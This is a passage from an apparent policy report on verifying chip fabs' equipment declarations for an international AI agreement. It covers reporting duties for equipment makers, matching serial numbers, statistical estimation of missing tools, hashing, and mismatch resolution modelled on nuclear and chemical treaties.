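The obvious solution is to require every maker to report, including Canon, Nikon and the Chinese companies. If some governments refused to join, members could bar their own fabs from buying tools from makers that don't report. The House committee recommends the harsher step of barring fabs anywhere from using American or allied tools alongside Chinese ones. A reporting rule would be fairer, because a Chinese maker could keep its foreign customers by filing the same list as everyone else. But it wouldn't help with a fab in a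 country outside the agreement that bought all its tools from makers in that country.

### Who should receive the reports

Reporting to a national authority is easier to set up than reporting to an international body. The authority can fine companies or search their offices, which an international body normally can't do, and it already handles their licence applications. Companies are also likely to trust their own government with customer lists more than they would trust a new organisation with staff from rival countries.

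The government that receives a report could change it before passing it on. Suppose Lam's list shows 30 tools in an American fab that has declared 25. If the US government wanted to protect the fab, it could delete five lines, and the two lists would then match. Foreign suppliers' lists would be safer, though the Dutch government might still leave a scanner in Arizona off ASML's list to help an ally.

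China would object to national reporting for a different reason. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments would receive lists of the tools in Chinese fabs, and could use them to choose the next targets for export controls. The United States can probably demand the American companies' lists already, but it can't easily get ASML's. China would want a rule against using the reports for export controls, but it would have little way of knowing whether the other governments were obeying it.

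Direct reporting to an international body would avoid both problems. But one leak could reveal what equipment every major chipmaker has, and a company that lied would face no penalty unless its own government acted.

Equipment makers would probably do best to file the same report with their national authority and the international body on the same day. The international body could then see whether a government had altered anything, and the government could punish a company that filed a false list. If China objected to other governments holding details of its fabs, the national authority could receive the report encrypted, and the international body could release the key only when it needed the government to investigate a company. If the companies objected to the international body holding their lists, it could keep only a digital fingerprint of each report, a short code that changes if anyone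 edits a single line, and ask for the full list when it had a declaration to check.

### A specimen clause

A reporting clause needs a penalty that a large company would notice. The maximum fine for ignoring a BIS survey is $10,000. In its 2024 financial year, Lam took in that much from currently restricted Chinese companies about every minute and a half. The prison sentence of up to a year is a more serious threat, but it applies only to wilful violations. EU competition law allows fines of up to 1% of a company's yearly revenue for giving investigators false information. Lam's worldwide revenue that year was about $15 billion, so its maximum fine would be roughly $150 million.

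Someone must also discover an offence before it can be penalised. The House committee recommends paying whistleblowers who report serious export violations, including people inside China, and an agreement could offer the same reward to an engineer who reported a machine missing from a list.

An honest company shouldn't face a fine because a customer moved a tool without telling it. The specimen below therefore penalizes false entries but allows outdated ones, as long as the company gives the date of its last contact. The first deadline and 90-day updates come from the register of chip clusters in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the 30-day notices extend the RFF rule on installations.

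An agreement could require each party to make companies in its territory that manufacture, refurbish or resell equipment for processing or inspecting 300-millimetre wafers report on that equipment, wherever in the world it is. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each company would have to list every such machine it has ever delivered, unless it has evidence that the owner has scrapped it. The list would give each machine's serial number, model, chambers, last known owner and building, installation date, and the date and type of the company's last contact with it, but no prices, recipes or production data. Each company would update its list every 90 days and report any delivery, installation, relocation or retirement within 30 days of learning of it. It would file identical copies on the same day with its national authority and the agreement's secretariat, which could use the reports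 only to verify the agreement and could not show one company's reports to another. Each party would ensure that no law or contract in its territory prevents or penalises this reporting. It would fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for knowingly filing a false report, omitting a machine or failing to report, and would make it a crime for an individual to falsify a report. A company would face no penalty for an error that it corrects within 30 days of discovering it, or for an outdated entry that gives the true date of last contact.

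## How to compare the two lists

A checker can compare an equipment maker's report with a fab's declaration line by line only if both sides fill in the same form, describe the same day and use the same definitions. The five companies didn't do this in their answers to the House committee. When both sides do, a computer can do most of the matching by looking for each serial number on both lists. It is harder to decide what the unmatched lines mean and to estimate how many machines are missing from both lists.

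### What both sides should report

Seven fields would be enough for most tools. A tool with several chambers would also need a line for each chamber beneath its own.

| Field | What to enter | Confusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The name on the machine's plate | Listing the broker who sold it |
| Model | The model at delivery and, after an upgrade, the current one | One scanner under two names |
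| Serial number | The maker's number, copied from the plate | Fabs' own asset numbers |
| Site | A building on a list of sites that everyone uses | A city or company name that covers several fabs |
| Installation date | The day the customer accepted the machine in this building | Delivery dates, which can be months earlier |
| Status | One code from a fixed list | "Active", which could mean running or merely owned |
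| Last physical confirmation | The day someone last read the plate, and who it was | Old entries that look new |

A fab can update the last field in a day or two by sending a technician to read the machines' plates. The equipment maker's date will often be years old. A later parts order or data transfer shouldn't replace that date, since neither proves that anyone saw the machine.

The nearest model for such a form is New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique code. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that each country could choose its own codes but couldn't change one after reporting it. If a missile sat inside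 a canister, its owner had to repeat the code on the outside so that inspectors could read it without opening the canister. A fab could likewise repeat the code on the outside of a scanner whose plate is behind a panel.

The treaty's database also had separate marks for data that didn't apply and data that a country would supply later. A fab's form needs both, because a blank installation date could mean that the machine is still in its crates or that nobody has looked up the date.

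### The same day for both lists

Both lists should show the fab's tools as of the same date, such as 31 December, even if the two sides file weeks later. If ASML's list showed the tools as of 31 December and the fab's list showed them as of 20 January, two scanners that arrived in between would look like machines that ASML had failed to report.

New START gave each country 30 days after every six-month period to file its update. A similar gap would give late reports time to reach head office, such as an engineer's report of a visit on 30 December. Anything that happened by the reference date belongs on the list, even if head office heard about it later. Notices of changes between updates could follow the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* for START, the 1991 predecessor of New START. Those notices gave the type of item, its location and the date of the change, as well as the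 unique identifier for mobile missiles.

Fabs and equipment makers would be wise to save a copy of their databases on the reference date, because it is hard to reconstruct later what was true on a past date. The US Census Bureau faces this difficulty when it checks each census with a second survey, which asks a sample of households who was living there on census day. In 2020 the pandemic delayed this survey, so most interviews took place between late September and mid-December, about six months or more after the reference date of 1 April. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says the delay probably made the answers less accurate. Fabs and equipment makers have better records than households do, but they could still have the same problem.

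### Machines that don't fit the form

A scanner could count from the day it leaves ASML's factory, even if the fab then leaves its crates closed for months. Because a scanner travels in many crates, its projection lens could count as the whole machine, and the crate holding the lens would carry the serial number. New START had similar rules for missiles. A new missile counted from the moment it left the factory, and a sealed canister counted as holding a missile until its owner launched the missile or took it out for destruction. If a missile travelled in stages, its first stage counted as the whole missile.

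ASML would list a scanner as in transit until the fab confirmed that it had arrived. The New START treaty limited a missile's journey between two sites to 30 days. A similar limit would stop an operator from keeping a machine "in transit" for a year.

The treaty's rules for bombers are a useful model for machines on loan. Each base listed the bombers that belonged there and, separately, the bombers that were there on the day, so one aircraft could appear at two bases. Only the home base's entry counted towards the limits. A fab agreement should likewise list a loaned machine at both fabs, but count it at the fab using it, because that is where it adds capacity.

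Research lines are harder to handle, and older treaties treat similar cases differently. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, exempted items that a country used only for research and development. New START kept test launchers on its declared lists and allowed each side no more than ten test bombers. The New START approach suits fabs better. A research line may contain the same scanners as a production line, so an exemption would encourage operators to label production lines as research. Research machines should stay on the list with their own status code.

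Machines that an owner is dismantling should stay on the list too. Article IX of the European treaty required a country to keep decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal at no more than eight declared locations and distinguishable from the rest. The treaty also capped the number a country could hold there at once. To limit abuse of the exemptions, it let other countries ask for an explanation if a country reported an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two annual exchanges in a row. An operator that still had a dozen scanners in crates after three years should also be asked to explain why.

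Ordinary repairs don't need a code. New START required notice within five days when a missile left its launcher for maintenance, but chipmaking tools stop for repairs so often that the same rule would overwhelm the checker with notices.

### A worked example

Suppose a site declares 40 immersion scanners. ASML's list has 46 at the same address, and 37 serial numbers appear on both lists.

| Group | Scanners | On ASML's list for the site | On the fab's list |
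|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers match | 37 | Yes | Yes |
| Moved to another declared site | 4 | Yes | No |
| Scrapped | 2 | Yes | No |
| Still in crates | 1 | Yes | No |
| Unexplained | 2 | Yes | No |
| Bought used | 2 | No | Yes |
| Made by Nikon | 1 | No | Yes |
| Total | 49 | 46 | 40 |

The checker starts with the nine scanners that only ASML lists. Four of their serial numbers appear in the same operator's declaration for another site, so ASML's addresses for those four are out of date. The operator has disposal records for two more. The fab should have declared another, which left ASML's factory in November and is still in crates. Nobody can explain the remaining two.

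Three scanners appear only on the fab's list. Two are ASML machines that the fab bought used, and ASML's worldwide list still has them at their previous owners' addresses. The third is a Nikon, which should appear in Nikon's own report.

So ASML's records were out of date for eight machines, and the fab made one mistake. The Nikon discrepancy isn't an error by either company, and two entries remain unexplained. At the site, 41 scanners are accounted for, and the total is 43 if those two are there.

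### Why totals aren't enough

In the example, nine machines appear only on one list and three appear only on the other. Twelve lines therefore disagree, but the totals differ by only six because extra machines on one list offset extra machines on the other.

A checker who saw only the totals would ask the fab to explain six scanners. The fab could truthfully document the four moves and the two disposals, which add up to six, and the checker would close the file. The checker would miss the two unexplained scanners and the one in crates, because the used machines and the Nikon offset them in the totals.

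Errors cancel in censuses as well. A second survey estimated that the 2020 US census missed about 5.8% of people living in households, but that the error in their total was only 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero. Duplicates, other mistaken entries and people the Census Bureau had added by statistical methods offset nearly all of the omissions.

A fab could also make the differences cancel out on purpose. Suppose ASML's list and the fab's both have 40 scanners, but only 36 serial numbers match. The four that only ASML lists are NXT:2050i models, and the four that only the fab lists are older NXT:1980i models that it bought used. The operator may have sold four scanners and bought cheaper replacements. Or it may have moved the newer ones to an undeclared building and bought the older ones to keep the count at 40. Separate totals for each model would expose this swap, but not one in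 which the replacements were also NXT:2050i scanners. Comparing serial numbers would expose both, and the checker would know which four machines to look for. If another declared fab has bought them, they will be on its list.

Nuclear treaties have also moved toward identifying individual items. Under START, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* applied only to missiles for mobile launchers. The US Air Force tracked other items by serial number in its own database but removed the numbers before sending treaty notices, according to its START instructions, *Administrative Tools*. New START then required identifiers for every missile and heavy bomber it covered, while letting the two governments release overall totals to the public. Since governments shared identifiers for nuclear missiles, fabs would need a strong reason to withhold serial numbers for scanners.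 A fab agreement could likewise require a serial number for each tool and allow the public release of totals.

### What each mismatch suggests

Nearly every kind of mismatch has both an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the maker's list | The fab moved, sold or scrapped the machine without telling the maker | The fab has hidden it |
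| Only on the fab's list | The fab bought it used, or from a maker that doesn't report | It came through a broker to avoid export controls, or it fills a gap in the count |
| Same serial number at two sites | One site filed an old list after a move | Someone has copied the plate onto another machine |
| Same serial number, different models | One side used the name from before an upgrade | The plate comes from an older machine |
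| Same tool, different numbers of chambers | Technicians moved a chamber between frames | The fab is understating its capacity |
| Same tool, different status | The fab shut it down after the maker's last visit | The fab is using a machine that it declares idle |
| Installation dates years apart | One side gave the date from a previous site | The machine spent the years between at an undeclared site |

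A machine that only the fab lists might not exist. If the agreement later required cuts, the fab could claim credit for scrapping a machine it never had.

The checker can clear up many mismatches without asking anyone by matching the lists for the whole world before looking at individual sites. In the example, this explains the four moved scanners and the two used ones. Apart from errors in ASML's own files, the machines that still appear only on ASML's list should be ones that an owner has scrapped, hidden, left out by mistake or sold outside the agreement.

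A single unexplained scanner is weak evidence of cheating, but a pattern among several can be stronger. Suppose that ten of the 46 scanners on ASML's list are the newest model, and that both unexplained scanners are among those ten. If the two discrepancies were random errors, the chance that both would involve the newest model is about 1 in 23. Across 30 similar sites, this would probably happen at least once by chance, so a checker couldn't treat it as proof. But fabs rarely sell or scrap their newest scanners, which also makes the innocent explanations less likely.

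### Estimating what neither list contains

Matching can't find a machine that is missing from both lists, but two overlapping lists can give an estimate of how many such machines there are. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The Census Bureau applies it to people, using the census and its second survey as the two lists. The formula is:

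estimated total = list A × list B ÷ matches

*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) sets out the assumptions behind dual system estimation. The population must not change between the two lists, and inclusion on one must not affect inclusion on the other. On at least one of the lists, every member of the population must have the same chance of inclusion. Neither list may contain duplicates or entries from outside the population, and the matching must have no errors.

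Because of these assumptions, the checker has to clean the lists before comparing them. The checker removes the four moved scanners and the two scrapped ones from ASML's list because they are no longer at the site, which leaves 40. The checker also removes the Nikon from the fab's list because ASML's records could never have included it, which leaves 39.

| | On the fab's list | Not on the fab's list |
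|---|---|---|
| On ASML's list | 37 | 3 |
| Not on ASML's list | 2 | Unknown |

The fab declared 37 of the 40 scanners on ASML's list, or 92.5%. If it declared the same share of all the ASML scanners at the site, the 39 it declared are 92.5% of the true number, which would be 39 × 40 ÷ 37, or about 42.2. The two lists together contain 42, so they have missed an estimated 0.2 of a scanner, which in practice means none. If the two unexplained scanners turned out to have left the site, the estimate would be 40.1 against 40 on the lists, so the lists would still have missed practically none.

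### Why the estimate reassures less than it seems

A second list kept for a different purpose can expose large omissions in the first. In the early 1940s the Census Bureau compared the 1940 census with draft registrations. Mulry and Mule (2022), in *Advances in the Use of Capture-Recapture Methodology*, report that 14.9% more Black men aged 21 to 35 had registered for the draft than the census had counted. For other men of the same age the figure was 2.8%.

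The two-list estimate requires that a machine missing from one list be no more likely than the rest to be missing from the other. Compiling the lists for separate purposes is not enough to ensure this. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes two ways the requirement can fail. The people compiling the lists may communicate, or some cases may by their nature be hard for anyone to record, even when separate offices compile the lists.

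A fab manager who had to declare 40 scanners might innocently ask ASML for a list of the ones at the site and copy it. Something similar happened in 1950, when the Census Bureau first surveyed households to check a census. Its interviewers carried the census's answers for each address in a sealed envelope, which they were supposed to open only after finishing the interview. Mulry and Mule describe reports that some interviewers opened the envelope and just verified what was in it. The survey estimated that the census had missed 2.1 million people, while the Bureau's analysts thought 3.7 million was the lowest reasonable figure. The survey had other weaknesses, so copying can't explain the whole gap.

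The Bureau now keeps the two operations separate, and even compiles a new list of addresses for the survey. An AI agreement could similarly forbid equipment makers from helping fabs with their declarations. The checker could also look for shared mistakes. If ASML's list and the fab's declaration both include a scanner that the fab scrapped years ago, one was probably copied from the other.

Hidden tools pose the other problem. A scanner that a fab wants to hide is likely to be one that ASML has lost track of, perhaps because it came through two brokers, so neither list includes it. Suppose the site had five such scanners. The true number of ASML machines would be 47, but the three known numbers in the table would not change, and the estimate would still be 42.2.

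Dependence between the lists can be measured by multiplying the number of matches by the number of machines missing from both lists, then dividing by the product of the two groups that appear on only one list. If the lists are independent, this ratio should be 1. With five scanners missing from both lists, it would be 37 × 5 ÷ (3 × 2), or about 31. The checker couldn't tell from the two lists which value was correct because, as *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) points out, the data behind such an estimate can't confirm that the lists are independent.

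A fab that hides scanners could even make the estimate match its declaration. Suppose it correctly guesses which 40 scanners ASML has on file, declares all of them plus two that ASML has no record of, and hides five others. The estimate would be 42 × 40 ÷ 40 = 42, the number the fab declared, although it has 47.

### Getting more from the estimate

Statisticians reduce the problem by dividing the population into groups whose members have similar chances of inclusion. For scanners, the obvious division is between those the fab bought new from ASML and those it bought used. Suppose only one of the 37 matched scanners was bought used. ASML then had the right address for all 36 new scanners the fab declared, but for only one of the three used ones. This suggests that an undeclared new scanner would probably be on ASML's list, while an undeclared used one could easily be missing. That difference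 is more useful to a checker than the estimated total, because it shows where to look. Three machines are far too few to measure a rate reliably, so the calculation would work better for a whole country than for one site.

A third list also helps, because testing whether two lists depend on each other requires one. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use this method to count cases of disease, recommends at least three sources. Tokyo Electron's records of coating tracks could be the third list for scanners. If those records listed 47 tracks for immersion scanners at the site and the other two lists had 42 scanners, someone should explain the other five tracks.

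The Census Bureau has used the ratio of men to women in birth and death records to correct its estimate of the number of men, because both the census and the second survey tend to miss young men. The ratio of scanners to tracks could similarly help correct for tools missing from both lists. It would be a weaker correction, because some tracks work without a scanner, fabs can buy tracks from other suppliers, and a broker might sell a scanner and its track together.

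Treaty checkers shouldn't handle unresolved cases the way the Bureau does. When interviewers can't establish whether a person appears on both lists, the Bureau estimates the probability that they do. That makes sense for counting a population, where individual errors matter little. But if a checker gave the two unexplained scanners a 90% chance of being harmless, the only suspicious entries in the file would be treated as a small adjustment to the total.

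The estimate is probably most useful where nobody is hiding tools on purpose, for example among thousands of etch tools spread over older fabs. There it can show roughly how many tools ordinary record-keeping has missed.

### Comparing lists in confidence

Fabs and equipment makers may not want an international body to read their full lists. ASML and a fab, for example, could each run their serial numbers through a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same string of characters. Nobody can work out a serial number from its string except by guessing. The checker can then count the strings that appear on both lists without seeing any serial numbers.

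Hashed serial numbers are easy to guess when there are few possibilities. If they had five digits, a laptop could hash all 100,000 in about a second and match the results to the list. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) addresses this by adding random numbers to the text before hashing it. The scheme was designed for a single declaration that North Korea might make about its nuclear sites. With two lists, ASML and the fab would have to add the same secret number, or the same scanner would have a different hash on each list. Anyone with both that number and the hashes could guess the serial numbers, so ASML and the fab would have to keep the number from the checker, and the checker would have to keep each side's hashes from the other.

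In the worked example, the checker would see 37 strings that matched and 12 that didn't. ASML would then reveal its nine unmatched machines and the fab its three. The 37 matched machines would stay secret, so a fab with an accurate declaration would reveal very little beyond the number of its machines.

Hashing makes typing errors much harder to find. If the fab writes 70481 for a scanner that ASML lists as 70418, a clerk comparing the plain lists would notice at once. The hashes of the two numbers would look unrelated, so the checker would see one scanner missing from the fab's declaration and another missing from ASML's list. The matches would fall from 37 to 36, the lines that disagree would rise from 12 to 14, and the two-list estimate would rise from 42.2 to 43.3. If 1% of the lines in a declaration of 10,000 tools contained such errors, the checker would have about 200 false mismatches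 to investigate.

Ordinary matching usually handles these errors by treating near-matches as possible links and having clerks decide the doubtful ones, as *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) describes. With hashes, the two sides would have to prevent the errors instead. They could scan barcodes from the plates, agree on how to write spaces and leading zeros, and add a check digit, a final digit calculated from the others to catch mistakes.

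Hashing the model, site and installation date separately would let the checker spot a line that matches in everything except the serial number. But the checker could then guess that the most common hash in the model column stands for the most common model, and gradually work out the rest.

A trusted third party would avoid most of these difficulties. An accounting firm or a small office within the treaty body could read both lists in plain text, correct the typing errors and report only the real mismatches. Software alone is unlikely to replace it. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of agreements that computer programs would carry out automatically, concludes that such agreements would still need a trusted third party to arbitrate. The main risk is again a leak, which the third party could make less likely by working on offline computers and deleting the lists after each round.

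Hashes would still be useful for preventing later changes to either list. Each side could publish a hash of its complete list before either handed anything over. A fab that then learned what ASML had filed couldn't change its own declaration without being detected. The fab could ask ASML before publishing its hash, though, so the ban on help with declarations would still matter.

The scheme by Philippe and colleagues goes further by letting a government commit to a full declaration and then reveal it one site at a time. If ASML reported delivering scanners to an address that nobody had mentioned, the checker could ask the government to prove whether its declaration included that address, without seeing the other sites.

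Revealing one site at a time makes ordinary mismatches harder to explain. In the worked example, the checker cleared the four moved scanners by finding them on another site's list. If that list were still secret, the checker would have six unexplained scanners instead of two. Zero-knowledge proofs, a newer technique, might help. They let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes using them to track warheads. An operator might use such a proof to show that the four serial numbers were on its list for some declared site, without revealing which one.

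The third party should probably get plain lists, with the hashes published beforehand, wherever governments accept this. Plain lists would let it catch typing errors far more cheaply than any coded comparison would. Matching by hash is a reasonable fallback for a country that refuses, provided the agreement also funds the extra staff needed to investigate false mismatches.

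## How to resolve mismatches

After matching the two lists, the checker has to find out why the remaining entries disagree. Similar mismatches arise under nuclear and chemical treaties, where the supplier country's reports are compared with the recipient country's. The nuclear rules are a good guide to following up a mismatch, and the chemical figures show how many mismatches can build up when nobody has to resolve them.

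### Nuclear equipment

The nuclear rules are in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt on top of their ordinary inspection agreements. A country that adopts it reports each export of certain nuclear equipment, including the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. If the IAEA asks, the importing country has to confirm the details. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) explains that these reports help the agency judge whether a country's declarations are consistent and complete.

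The IAEA's list of equipment includes complete reactors, pressure vessels, coolant pumps, machines that cut up spent fuel, and centrifuges. Each entry has a technical definition, and some have a minimum quantity. Zirconium tubes, for example, count only above 500 kilograms in any 12 months. The list grew out of a voluntary reporting scheme from 1993. The IAEA's Board of Governors can amend it, and changes take effect after four months. An AI agreement would need an equally quick way to add new tools.

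The IAEA's timetable is slow because countries have 60 days after the end of each quarter to report exports, and an importer has another 60 days to answer a request from the IAEA. The IAEA might therefore learn of a January shipment at the end of May and get the importer's answer at the end of July.

The IAEA's follow-up rules are a better model. Before sending inspectors to look into an inconsistency, the agency normally has to give the country a chance to explain it. It can send them first if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it still can't draw a conclusion until the country has had that chance. It has to give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with reasons. At the site, inspectors can look around, take samples and read production and shipping records. The agency has to tell the country the result within 30 days of establishing it.

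Under a fab agreement, inspectors should have a right to enter any address that an equipment maker has reported, whether or not the fab's government confirms it. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors less access outside declared nuclear sites. They can visit a place where the importing country has confirmed that the equipment went. If only the exporter has named the place, the IAEA can ask to collect environmental samples there, and inspectors can look around only if the samples don't settle the matter. That works for uranium, which leaves traces that a swab can pick up, but not for a scanner, which leaves none.

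### Chemical shipments

The IAEA doesn't publish how often importers and exporters disagree, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does. It administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, and Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses. Every year, members declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they sent to and received from every other member. The figures below come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) for 2019, OPCW (2022) for 2020 and OPCW (2025) for 2023.

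| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | Transfers that disagreed | Share | Countries involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

A transfer here is a year's total trade in one chemical between two countries. A disagreement counts only if the gap between the two countries' totals exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. So for seven in ten of these transfers, the gap is too large to be a rounding error.

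Most of the causes in the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) are mundane, and several have equivalents in chipmaking.

| Cause in chemical trade | Equivalent for chipmaking tools |
|---|---|
| Typing errors, litres entered as kilograms, or "1,500" meaning one and a half in some countries | A mistyped serial number |
| One chemical declared as another | A model listed under its old name |
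| A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January | The same |
| A stop in a third country or a free port | Storage in a broker's warehouse |
| A mixture that the seller declares as one product and the buyer as two | A tool that one side counts as a frame and the other as chambers |
| Different national minimums for reporting | Different definitions of a tool |

The mixture problem can produce three mismatches from one honestly declared shipment. In the OPCW's example, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture, while the importer declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other. None of the three entries matches an entry on the other list.

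The OPCW has tried to reduce the disagreements for years. Its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reports that the most common causes in 2015 were differences in national rules and in how countries collected the data. One remedy was to give the 33 most traded listed chemicals more specific customs codes in 2017. Seven of the listed chemicals, including phosgene, had previously shared a single code, which made them hard to tell apart in customs records.

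These codes haven't visibly reduced the mismatch rate. The Stimson Center describes the rates in earlier years as consistent with the 2019 rate, and the 2023 rate was almost the same. Some countries were slow to adopt the codes, which may have weakened their effect. In November 2024, national authorities were still discussing how best to resolve the mismatches, according to OPCW (2025).

Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. The sending and receiving countries must both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each shipment, and they did so for 47 of the 48 shipments in 2020 and 2023. But in 2020, one of the two countries left four of the 19 shipments out of its annual declaration. Separate notices for each shipment therefore worked better than a yearly total compiled from memory and customs data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a country that ships nerve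 agent a few times a decade probably takes more care over the paperwork than one that trades industrial chemicals every week.

Countries don't have to resolve mismatches between their chemical declarations. A country can confirm its figures by stating on the reply form that it checked them and found no error. The OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) notes that countries have discussed compliance concerns with each other directly, and that none has ever used the formal procedure for seeking clarification through the Executive Council, the convention's governing committee.

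### How far the comparison holds

Chipmaking tools should be much easier to match than chemicals. A scanner has a serial number and can't be diluted or split up and shipped under another name, as chemicals can. Countries also report chemicals only as annual totals, which hide errors in single shipments.

The comparison with nuclear and chemical transfer reports fails in two other ways. Those reports describe a single event, a border crossing, but a fab declaration covers machines that may have arrived 20 years ago and moved twice since, so the fab's and the equipment maker's records have much more time to diverge. Transfer reports also leave out domestic sales, so a scheme copied from them would miss Applied Materials' sales to an American fab and NAURA's to a Chinese one.

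### Six steps

A checker should take the easiest steps first and stop as soon as one explains the mismatch. The times and workloads below are rough estimates that no fab agreement has tested, though the inspection workload comes from chemical inspections.

| Step | Work | Time allowed | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical check | 10 minutes | 7 days | Typing errors, old model names, moves between declared sites |
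| Query to both sides | 3 hours | 14 days | Sales, scrapping or deliveries that one side forgot |
| Service and shipping papers | 1–2 days | 30 days | Where the machine went and who last worked on it |
| Dated photographs of the serial plate | 1 hour | 2 days | Minor errors about a machine that the fab says it has |
| Technician's visit | 2 days, mostly travel | 21 days | Whether the machine is real, and its model and chambers |
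| Inspection | 8–21 inspector days per site | 24 hours' notice | Whether the machine is anywhere in the building |

The first five steps take at most 74 days, so a checker could finish them before the next 90-day update.

A clerk looks for swapped digits and renamed models, and searches the other sites' lists for the machine. The clerk should correct a serial number only if no other machine has the number that the fab wrote. Otherwise the correction could merge the records of two real scanners.

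**Query to both sides.** The checker writes to the fab and the equipment maker on the same day and asks each for the machine's history. Neither letter should reveal what the other side reported, because a fab that knows ASML's last service date can falsely claim it sold the machine a week later. The OPCW's form asks countries to choose the cause of a mismatch from a list, and for some causes the reply automatically amends the country's declaration. Fabs' replies should work the same way, so that an operator can't change its account later. The list would also make it easy to notice an operator that repeatedly reports its newest machines as scrapped.

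To resolve a mismatch, the checker uses whatever legal powers the agreement provides to collect invoices, transport documents, customs entries and repair reports. The six-digit international customs code for chipmaking machines covers both immersion scanners and etch tools, so customs entries need careful reading. The best documents come from someone with no stake in the answer, such as the haulage firm. Documents can show that a scanner left a fab, but the checker needs the buyer's records, and preferably the buyer's declaration, to show where it ended up.

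**Photographs.** If the fab says that it has the machine, the checker can skip the papers and ask for photographs, which take an hour instead of a day or two. The checker sends a code that morning, and the technician holds it beside the machine's nameplate to show that the picture is new. Nothing else should be in the picture, since a screen in the background might display a recipe. The original file also helps, because its data can be compared with other records. When Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine an incident in 2024, the OPCW's team checked the date, time, device and location data in digital files against Ukraine's records. But software can now generate a convincing picture of a metal plate, so photographs are useful for clearing up honest mistakes but are poor evidence against a determined cheat.

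**A technician's visit** is usually enough to settle a dispute about a machine's description. Someone who knows the model compares the machine's nameplate with the numbers on major parts and in the software, and counts the chambers. A visit can't settle a dispute about a missing machine, because the fab decides which rooms the technician sees.

Inspectors from the treaty body search the building, including any room large enough for the missing machine. A scanner takes weeks to dismantle and move, so a fab given 24 hours' notice has little chance to hide one, though it could still change a serial plate. If the inspectors don't find the machine, that doesn't prove the fab scrapped it, because it could be at another address.

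The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, which took an average of about 11 inspector days each (2,223 in total), ranging from about 8 at ordinary chemical plants to 21 at Schedule 1 sites. At an assumed $1,500 a day for salary and travel, an inspection would cost roughly $12,000 to $31,000, which is tiny compared with the price of a scanner. Baker roughly calculated that direct inspection costs for AI chips in data centres would be lower than, or similar to, those that countries already accept for nuclear verification.

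Inspectors are good at correcting records. In 108 of the 200 inspections, OPCW inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declaration. Errors in the declarations also sent inspectors to three sites that were not subject to inspection. But at 200 inspections a year, the OPCW would need about 25 years to visit all 5,072 sites it can inspect. A fab agreement would cover far fewer sites, but it would still need the earlier steps to decide where inspectors should go first.

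Suppose 10,000 declared tools produce 500 mismatches. The clerical check leaves 200 of them unresolved, queries leave 80, papers leave 30 and photographs leave 10. The last 10 need visits from technicians, and three of them lead to inspections. The work would take about 260 working days, a little more than one person works in a year. Queries and papers would account for three-quarters of that time, so clean lists would save more effort than faster inspections.

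### Should equipment makers' engineers act as inspectors?

The House committee's idea of having equipment makers inspect their customers' fabs is appealing for resolving mismatches because an ASML engineer can tell an NXT:1980i from a newer model at a glance. The treaty body would struggle to hire inspectors as skilled.

But the mismatch is a dispute between the fab and the engineer's employer. If ASML's file is wrong, its engineer has a reason to blame the fab. The engineer may also need the fab's goodwill for years of future work, which is a reason to side with the fab. If service engineers also acted as inspectors, fabs might keep them away. In China's advanced fabs, the US service ban and the risk to local staff would rule out many of these engineers.

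Engineers might also learn about their competitors' tools. For example, a Lam engineer searching an etch bay for one missing tool could count all of Tokyo Electron's and Applied Materials' tools there.

The treaty body's own inspectors should read the plates and write the report, with an engineer from the equipment maker there to advise when a machine is hard to identify. The treaty body should pay for the engineer's time. The fab's staff could accompany the inspectors and the engineer, as a country's representatives can accompany IAEA inspectors as long as they don't cause delays. Governments would probably also want the right to reject particular people, which the Additional Protocol gives them for inspectors.

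On ordinary service calls, engineers should record only the serial number of the machine they came to repair. That would update the date the machine was last physically confirmed without turning a repair into a search. For technicians' visits, the treaty body could hire retired engineers, provided they no longer hold shares in their old employer or consult for it.

### What the second list saves

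Without equipment makers' records, inspectors would have to choose machines at random. Suppose a fab declares 40 tools and misdescribes four of them, and inspectors have time to check 10. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that they find at least one false entry is:

1 − C(36, 10) ÷ C(40, 10) ≈ 0.70

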